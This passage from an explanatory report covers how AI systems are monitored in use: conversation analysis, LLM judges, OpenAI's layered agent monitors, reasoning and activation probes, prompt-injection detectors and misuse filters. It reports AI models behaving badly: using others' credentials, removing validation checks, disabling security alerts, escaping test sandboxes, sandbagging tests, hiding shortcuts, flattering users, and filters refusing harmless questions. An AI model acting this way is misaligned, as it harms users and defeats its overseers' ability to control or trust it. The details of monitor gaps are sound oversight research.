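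Anthropic acknowledged the general risk from planted conversations but questioned whether such an attack would work in practice. The conversations would have to fall within a sampling period that Anthropic announces only afterwards, be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic, and get past human review. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users in data it was about to publish. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

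Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers with inside knowledge of a study, such as outside researchers or their acquaintances. This objection has some merit because Anthropic's first outside partners began work in February 2026, before the sampled conversations took place in April and May. But a partner would still need to get enough planted conversations into the sample. The attack shows that Clio's design does not guarantee protection against a determined attacker, though in the audit, skilled people with ordinary access found nothing.

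Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. An analysis M satisfies it if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Under differential privacy, a published result would be almost as likely if any one person had never used the service. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger protection. Analysts usually provide this protection by adding random noise to their counts. If each person changes a count by at most one, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough for ε = 1. But if 100 counts cover the same people and must together stay within ε = 1, the simplest accounting requires a standard deviation of about 141 for each count. That noise hardly affects a topic with 100,000 users, but it hides one with 100.

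Tamkin and colleagues wrote that formal privacy guarantees were difficult to apply to rich text descriptions. Google has since built Urania, a system that applies differential privacy to both the grouping and the follow-up questions. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google's researchers used it to study what people asked the company's image generator for, without looking at the images or individual conversations. Kairouz, one of Clio's critics, also works at Google.

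Clio's minimum cluster sizes have a similar drawback. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01 per cent of conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If the minimum were 50, Clio would drop those conversations or merge them with others. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

### Who can check the results

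Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) concedes that only a few laboratories hold data on real use. Outsiders can read what the laboratories publish, which often addresses the laboratories' own questions, or study public collections, which lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, investigate their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. The Stanford group found, contrary to earlier research, that in over half of conversations people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo.

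The partners were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But the company chose partners it already knew, reviewed the results before handing them over, and made the final decision on what to share. It altered or removed fewer than 5 per cent of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. It has published the rest.

The partners could not read the conversations to check Claude's answers. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

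Researchers can also get conversation records directly from users. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed ChatGPT and Gemini histories that paid volunteers shared through a data company. Collecting records this way lets researchers study rival services together, which no developer can do with its own records alone. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used donated ChatGPT histories to examine what AI systems can infer about users after personal details are removed. However, volunteers may differ from other users and may withhold the conversations that would matter most.

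### What the records leave out

Even complete access to conversation records would not reveal why someone asked a question. A novelist and a person planning violence may type the same sentence, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot distinguish the two. They also note that someone could split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests to different models. The records also don't show what people did with an answer, so measuring effects requires studies that follow the users.

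Much business use is missing too. Tamkin and colleagues left out business customers, as did the 2026 pilot. The Economic Index includes programs that call Claude through Anthropic's own interface, but not those that reach it through another company. Since October 2026, Anthropic's large customers have been able to analyse samples of their own staff's conversations, with the results going to the customer, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують* (Finance.ua). If a nurse at the clinic pastes a letter into a personal account, that use is missing from the clinic's records and appears in the developer's records as consumer use.

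One company's figures are also weak evidence of how much a country uses AI overall. According to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026), India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. The newspaper notes that the ranking may not measure overall AI adoption, since Indians may be using other services.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in conversation records, because anyone can run them on a private computer without the developer receiving any record. Companies that host these models for customers may keep logs, but the logs stay with each host, and hundreds of hosts may serve the same model. People with something to hide also have the most reason to use a private copy. Suppose 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot for fake identity documents, and the company starts blocking them. If 600 of them switch to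 a model on their own computers, the company will record 60 per cent fewer people asking, although the total has not changed. Download counts are a poor substitute for these missing records, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a business with a million customers, and some downloaded models may never be run.

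## Checking outputs and agent actions in use

The records that show what people ask an AI system also contain its replies, which the clinic can check the same day.

Automatic rules are the cheapest method and can cover every reply. One rule can search for a number followed by "mg", because the assistant's instructions forbid naming a drug dose. Another can check that each appointment the assistant offers is in the calendar. Rules only work for faults with a fixed form. The dose rule would miss "take half a tablet" and would wrongly flag a reply that repeats the dose a patient mentioned. A reader has to judge whether a reply took a symptom seriously enough.

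### Choosing what people read

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest listing the main things people try to do with a system and the worst way each can go wrong. For someone checking symptoms, the main danger is a reply that doesn't mention a warning sign, though an alarmist reply also does harm. They grade accuracy, safety and usefulness separately because an accurate reply can still be dangerous, for instance if it gives precise details that help someone harm themselves.

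Suppose the clinic has 1,400 conversations a week and a nurse can read 100. In 70 of them, the patient mentioned a warning sign such as breathlessness and the assistant still advised staying at home. A random sample of 100 would contain about five of these. The nurse could instead read 50 of the 70 and 50 of the other 1,330. If she finds five faulty replies in the first group and one in the second, the fault rates are 10 and 2 per cent. Weighting each group by its size gives an overall rate of (70 × 0.10 + 1,330 × 0.02) / 1,400, or 2.4 per cent. The rate in her sample is higher, at 6 per cent, because she read a larger share of the risky conversations. The clinic learns much more about the risky group this way, but its overall estimate is a little less precise, with a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 1.5.

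Human review does not grow with traffic. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how to combine human labelling with LLM judges.

### Checking the judge

An LLM judge receives a conversation and a written set of criteria, and returns a grade. Before relying on it, the clinic needs to compare its grades with a person's on the same cases. The 200 urgency levels that a doctor and a judge both assessed in the earlier example break down like this:

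| | Doctor: correct | Doctor: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 168 | 14 | 182 |
| Judge: wrong | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The two agree on 182 of 200 cases, or 91 per cent. But a judge that marked every case correct would agree with the doctor 86 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark, then

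κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here c is 0.86 × 0.91 + 0.14 × 0.09 = 0.795, so κ is about 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The table also shows that the judge caught only 14 of the 28 wrong answers. For a clinic that wants to find mistakes, that 50 per cent detection rate matters more than the 91 per cent agreement. A second doctor should grade the same cases, because a judge is unlikely to agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another.

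Agreement can be much lower on matters of taste. For instance, GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between chatbots 68.34 per cent of the time, which is a kappa of only about 0.37 if each side wins half the time. Each judge therefore needs validating on its own task, and again whenever its model or instructions change.

Judges also have biases. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a criticism of any conversation if asked for one, and the same applies to a judge asked what went wrong. Some biases are easy to test for. If a judge compares two replies, the clinic can swap their order to see whether the verdict changes. It can also pad a reply with harmless sentences to see whether length alone raises its grade.

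Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. Pan and colleagues support this preference with experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If an assistant makes a mistake in 1 per cent of cases and its judge independently misses 10 per cent of them, one reply in 1,000 is an undetected mistake. If the judge has the same misconception as the assistant, the figure could approach one in 100. One workshop participant told NIST that recording a monitor's uncertainty is "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

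### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users also rate replies by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings are easy to collect, but few people give them (about 5 per cent of users at Stanford's hospital). Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints alone are enough to monitor health systems. A more serious problem is that users may like a system's faulty behaviour, as OpenAI discovered in spring 2025.

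On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had 500 million weekly users, according to its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had also supported delusions.

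OpenAI traced the fault to reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes replies, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably also encouraged sycophancy.

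The company had checked the update in several ways before the full release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets | Generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | These users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

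OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the new version. The test compared thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. OpenAI also used the ratings both to train the model and to measure whether training had worked, so the test was not an independent check. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on what users enjoyed.

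Once the model reached everyone, users widely reported excessive flattery, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI was monitoring early use, internal signals and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

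In its first statement about GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy, but no release test measured whether GPT-4o followed it.

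OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to run early trials with volunteers in some cases, and to announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made a flattering model more dangerous than the company had assumed in its testing.

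### What to check when a system acts

A reviewer can judge a single reply on its own, but an agent carries out a series of steps with tools, and its final reply can be perfect even if it did something without permission along the way. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to move an appointment, and the agent is denied access to the calendar. It finds a colleague's password in a shared folder, logs in, moves the appointment and reports success. The patient gets the right slot, and a reviewer would find the fault only in the middle of the trace.

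Similar behaviour has occurred in tests. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company uses AI agents to provoke misbehaviour in its models. These agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

The monitor of an agent therefore reads the user's instructions, any reasoning the model wrote, each tool call and its result, and the final message, in sequence. Pan and colleagues ask whether the agent followed its own procedure, for instance by choosing the right tool, checking its results and stopping after a few failed attempts. They ask separately whether its actions stayed within what it was authorised to do. The agent with the borrowed password may have followed its procedure well and still violated its authorisation. Pan and colleagues count a correct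 answer after unsound reasoning as a failure, since the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. They count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks evidence and asks a person.

A monitor can only check whether an agent's actions are allowed if someone has written down what the agent may do. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying the agent's permitted tools, its targets and the actions that need human confirmation as carefully as for a junior operator, while limiting its access as one would for an untrusted account. Vague instructions cause problems for both the agent and the monitor. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because they arrived through Slack.

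### How an alert reaches a person

Developers have published the most detail about monitoring agents inside their own companies. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from 29 October, describes a system with four layers, which spends little computing power on most activity and more on suspicious cases. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the layers work as follows:

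- Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern. OpenAI accepts many false alarms here. It also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers did not flag.
- A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- An investigating agent reads the rest of the history, reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to test the evidence. One type of investigator looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
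- For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random 5 per cent sample lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the first layer misses. Suppose the classifiers leave 980,000 sessions unflagged, and the reviewer finds five real problems in a random 49,000 of them. The best estimate is then 5 / 0.05 = 100 problems across all the unflagged sessions, though with only five cases the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 230. The estimate includes only problems the reviewer can recognise, and each missed session has only a 5 per cent chance of a second look.

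Later layers reduce the alerts to a number people can handle. Because real problems are rare, most flags are false, as they were with the crisis detectors. Suppose ten of 100,000 sessions in a day contain an unauthorised action. A reviewer that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces about 1,009 flags. If the investigating agent passes on 90 per cent of the real cases and 2 per cent of the false ones, people receive about 28 alerts, eight of them real. Two of the ten real cases never reach a person, and a third layer that made the same kind of errors would lose more.

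Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors all internal Codex traffic and, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. Some of this monitoring covers training rather than deployment, but staff who use Codex for their daily work are using a deployed system. OpenAI also monitors part of its customers' use, with adjustments.

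Internal Codex traffic skips the first layer and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks a session at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. If neither happens for two hours, the agent could do damage throughout that time before the first check. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running on those tests. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system, the first alert to the security team came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is a weak test, because OpenAI already knew what the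 agents had done when it strengthened the monitors. A case in September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Anthropic announced similar steps on 31 August, after its own models had attacked outside systems during tests. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic's new system blocks a model that tries to escape a test environment or gains internet access, and alerts the people overseeing the task. The company also planned to extend monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

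Monitoring live agents gives OpenAI evidence that tests cannot provide. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made those models look worse than they were, whereas the usual worry is that tests make models look better. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use.

OpenAI lists several limits of live monitoring. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and its researchers' work may not resemble that of its customers. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the agent would have done next. When OpenAI compares models by replaying past agent sessions, it also needs another language model to imitate the tools, based on a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool results. Errors in the imitation can reveal to the model being tested that the setting is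 artificial.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor evidence of intent. If an agent deletes a folder, its reasoning may show whether it mistook the folder for a temporary one or wanted to get rid of a failed test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

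A model's written reasoning does not always match what it does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. The models also used words such as "marinade" and "watchers" in odd ways that were hard to interpret.

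A developer can accidentally train a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have recorded a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

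The result limits how developers can use alerts. If a monitor finds an agent planning to skip a check, the developer can change the agent's permissions, rewrite its instructions or fix the training task that rewarded skipping. Training the model not to write such plans would reduce alerts even if the agent skipped just as many checks.

### Reading internal activity

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can provide evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI's first layer uses activation probes for this. In its simplest form, a probe takes a list of activations h and calculates a score

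s = w · h + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled as harmless or concerning. The probe raises a flag when s exceeds a threshold. It costs very little, because the model has already computed h to produce its reply. OpenAI is still studying whether its probes detect kinds of misbehaviour that were not among the examples, which is one reason for the random 5 per cent.

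Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders to turn a model's activations into sentences. One part describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description. Training makes the rebuilt numbers match the originals as closely as possible. According to The Decoder, Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It did not write that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method found signs of test recognition more than 5 per cent of the time, while in most of them the model almost never wrote that it might be in a test.

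These descriptions need checking too. Training rewards text from which the second part can rebuild the numbers, whether or not a person would interpret it correctly, so a fluent description may still be misleading. Researchers can estimate how often the descriptions are right by comparing them with what the model does next, or by using tests whose answers are already known.

Such tools are becoming more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team has therefore turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work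 that can produce results within about 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on the team's tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Only a company that runs the model itself can use them. The clinic rents its model, so it cannot read the activations and has to rely on the assistant's words and actions.

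## Watching for attacks and misuse

If the clinic's assistant reveals another patient's record, the cause may be an ordinary fault or a deliberate attack. Security monitoring helps protect the system from attackers, who may want to steal its data, copy the model or turn it against its own users. It also helps stop customers from using the system to harm others, for instance by writing fraudulent letters or breaking into a network. An attack harms the clinic, its patients or its vendor, so they have a reason to look for it. The victims of misuse may never have heard of the system, and often only the company that runs the model has records that would reveal the misuse.

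At the opening of a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, NIST proposed separate guidance for attacks on AI and for harm from misuse or malfunction. The categories overlap. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued there that a request that gets past a provider's limits on a hosted model is a security incident as well as misuse.

An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. For example, an agent that deletes files it was never told to delete has caused a control incident, but if it was following an instruction hidden in a letter, the deletion is an attack. The missing files look the same in both cases, so an investigator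 needs the trace to tell which it was.

### Prompt injection

Conventional software mostly keeps commands separate from data. A payroll program does not carry out an order typed into its address field. A language model receives a clinic's instructions, a patient's message and an uploaded letter as one stream of tokens, with no firm barrier between them. The Center for Internet Security regards this as the primary weakness, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves them in a web page, email or document that the system reads later, so the user may be the victim.

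Training a model to resist attacks helps but is not enough, so developers add detectors that check incoming material. These raise many false alarms if their training examples are poor. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested activation probes on six models. A probe with standard training flagged a median of 80 per cent of texts that matched the attacks but contained no injection, and 98 per cent of harmless texts that resembled attacks. It had largely learned to recognise the surroundings in which attacks appeared. Adding both kinds of harmless text to the training data cut the rates to 17 and 11 per cent, and the probe still flagged nearly all plain-text attacks.

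The improvement matters to a clinic because medical letters are full of harmless instructions, such as "repeat the blood test in two weeks". But in applications outside the training, the standard probe stopped more of the successful attacks, a median of 87 per cent compared with 74 per cent for the improved probe, at a similar cost. The clinic would therefore want to include examples from its own letters in the training. Even then, most flags would be false if attacks were rare, as with the sepsis alerts, and the study assumes that a second, more careful check follows each flag.

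### Why ordinary security tools miss it

Most organisations already monitor their networks, their computers and phones (endpoints), and the accounts that log in. Attendees at the May workshop described in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) heard that these tools may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised agent actions, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

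Suppose a patient's letter contains a hidden instruction to email the day's appointment list to a stranger, and the clinic's agent follows it. The network monitor records a connection to the email service that the clinic uses all day. The endpoint monitor searches for malicious programs and finds none, because the letter is only text. The identity monitor records that the agent logged in with its own valid account and opened a calendar it is allowed to open. The evidence of the attack is in the text the model read just before it acted.

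Workshop participants therefore recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", which records activity inside the AI system that conventional tools miss. For the clinic, that would mean keeping each trace's prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. Responders need these records because a model may not repeat its behaviour when they rerun the same input. But the records may hold sensitive information, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants saw a tension between preserving and protecting them.

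Account records are still useful because an agent works through accounts and access tokens. The system that receives the agent's requests writes the log, so the agent cannot easily alter it. A security executive's opinion piece in TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October guidance for not including accounts and tokens among the things to monitor. The clinic's email log would show that the list went to an unfamiliar address, and the trace would show why. If a vendor hosts the agent, however, the clinic holds only the log, because the trace is with the vendor.

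### Filters on requests and replies

Developers usually start guarding against misuse with filters, which are classifiers that read requests, replies or both and block those that seem dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed to run its filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's 2025 version had increased computing by 23 per cent and refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic.

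In the new version, a probe scores every exchange from the model's own activations as the model writes. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a small language model trained for the task, and the system combines the two scores. Both judge the reply together with the request, because a disguised reply can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, and paid testers to look for ways past them:

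| Design | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

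The clearest gain is lower overhead, which falls to less than 1 per cent if the 23 per cent figure applies to the earlier design here. The fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates the progress, because the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent in this comparison and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The evidence for better protection is also weak. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, when the lightweight-filter design's rate would have produced 1.7 on average. Even at the earliest design's rate, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. A more reassuring result is that nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions in about 1,700 hours.

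The 0.05 per cent refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the filter judged real traffic without blocking it. The rate includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on false ones. At 5 million queries a day, the filter would wrongly refuse at most 2,500 of them. The rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the filter missed.

Cyber misuse is harder to filter, because attackers' questions resemble those of network defenders and ordinary programmers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google has deployed against it. A probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone while using it less than 10 per cent of the time. Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned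 them. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

### The cost of caution

A developer can catch more misuse by also blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 and sent them to a less capable model, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the filters triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, and reports customer complaints about refusals of harmless requests.

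That average hides large differences between subjects. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, first with refused questions passed to Claude Opus 4.8 and then with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the second method lowered its score on a broad index only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. So the filters must have diverted at least 37 per cent of those questions, which were all harmless exam material.

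Anthropic later rewrote the rules behind the biology filter, which cut diversions to another model by about 85 per cent in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. The model can now answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Before the change, a clinic that had built its assistant on Fable 5 at launch might have had ordinary medical questions refused or answered by a weaker model. Virology and toxicology questions still go to another model. By contrast, Anthropic concedes that a newer filter against cyber misuse flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

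Anthropic at first hid its safeguards from users for one category of requests, help with developing advanced language models. In a statement that Willison quotes, it explained that a visible filter takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, and that a hidden one can target requests more narrowly. It then called hiding the filter "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible. A hidden filter also interferes with customers' monitoring, because they would measure a drop in quality and have no way to find its cause.

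### From a flagged request to a banned account

A filter checks one exchange at a time, but a harmful project may consist of requests that each look legitimate, so developers also examine what an account does over weeks. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone with a harmful project, and such a person is 1.2 times as likely as an honest specialist to send each of the account's requests. After 40 requests, the odds of misuse have risen by a factor of 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, but they are still only about 1 in 70. If the user also hides their location, and people with harmful projects do so 50 times as often as others, the probability rises to about 42 per cent, which is uncertain enough to need a human investigator. In reality the evidence builds up more slowly, because requests from one project resemble each other.

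In one of Anthropic's cases from May 2026, a filter flagged a request for help with a grant application, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The user had links to a military research institute and tried to get around the model's refusal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the purpose was benign, since vaccine researchers do similar work. Anthropic closed the accounts because the users combined sensitive research with concealment.

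Anthropic told government authorities and other companies about its biology cases but did not name the scientists publicly, because exposure might have harmed legitimate research. It also limited some suspicious accounts to older, weaker models instead of banning them. This reduces the harm from a wrong decision and lets the company keep observing the account.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

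Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known report of this kind. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it calls Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude Code to try to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

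The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each operation into small technical tasks that looked acceptable individually. At the peak of the activity, the group sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The report gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

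Other parts of the account are also open to question. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but does not explain the calculation. People still chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to intrusion. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so a large share of the activity may have achieved little. The report presents no evidence for linking the group to China. It also leaves out technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the group.

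### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives outsiders more to check. One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic attributed the operation to Russian espionage, which agrees with public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. The report also includes technical indicators. The group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software, and to rebuild the software until they did not. Defenders who rely on known signatures would therefore gain little from recognising one version, which makes the AI company's own records more valuable as evidence.

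In another case, criminals stole a victim's API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to an AI service, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects the criminals of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. The AI company's records attributed the requests to the victim. A clinic could catch such a theft by comparing the calls in its own server log with those on its vendor's bill. If the clinic made 1,600 calls yesterday and the vendor billed 2,300, someone else may have the key.

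Developers can also copy a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Each question may look ordinary, so the signs of copying are the volume of questions and coordination across accounts. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

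### What threat reports leave out

These publications are case reports, so they are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and of how one company noticed it, but not of how common it is. Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A company that finds 10 groups in one year and 20 in the next may have faced twice as much misuse, or it may have become twice as likely to catch each group.

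The reports also cover only one provider. Anthropic's 2025 report acknowledges that the company can see only how Claude is used. If a group divides its work between providers, or does part of it on a private copy of an open-weight model, each company may have too little evidence to act.

Two companies could estimate how many groups they both miss by comparing lists of the groups they have caught, which neither could do from its own records alone. Suppose one finds 40 groups, the other finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The second company has caught 6 of the first company's 40, or 15 per cent. If it catches that share of all groups, its 30 groups would be 15 per cent of about 200, of which the two companies have found 64. The estimate assumes that every group uses both services and that one company's chance of catching a group does not depend on whether the other catches it. Careless groups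 probably get caught by both, which would make the true total higher than 200.

### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, runs a channel for such exchanges. Its slides for the May workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list what members share: weaknesses such as ways round a model's safeguards, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A warning about a new way past filters fits this list well, because every member can test its own model against that method. The list does not clearly cover information about people or groups a company has banned for attacking others, though another provider would need that information to recognise them.

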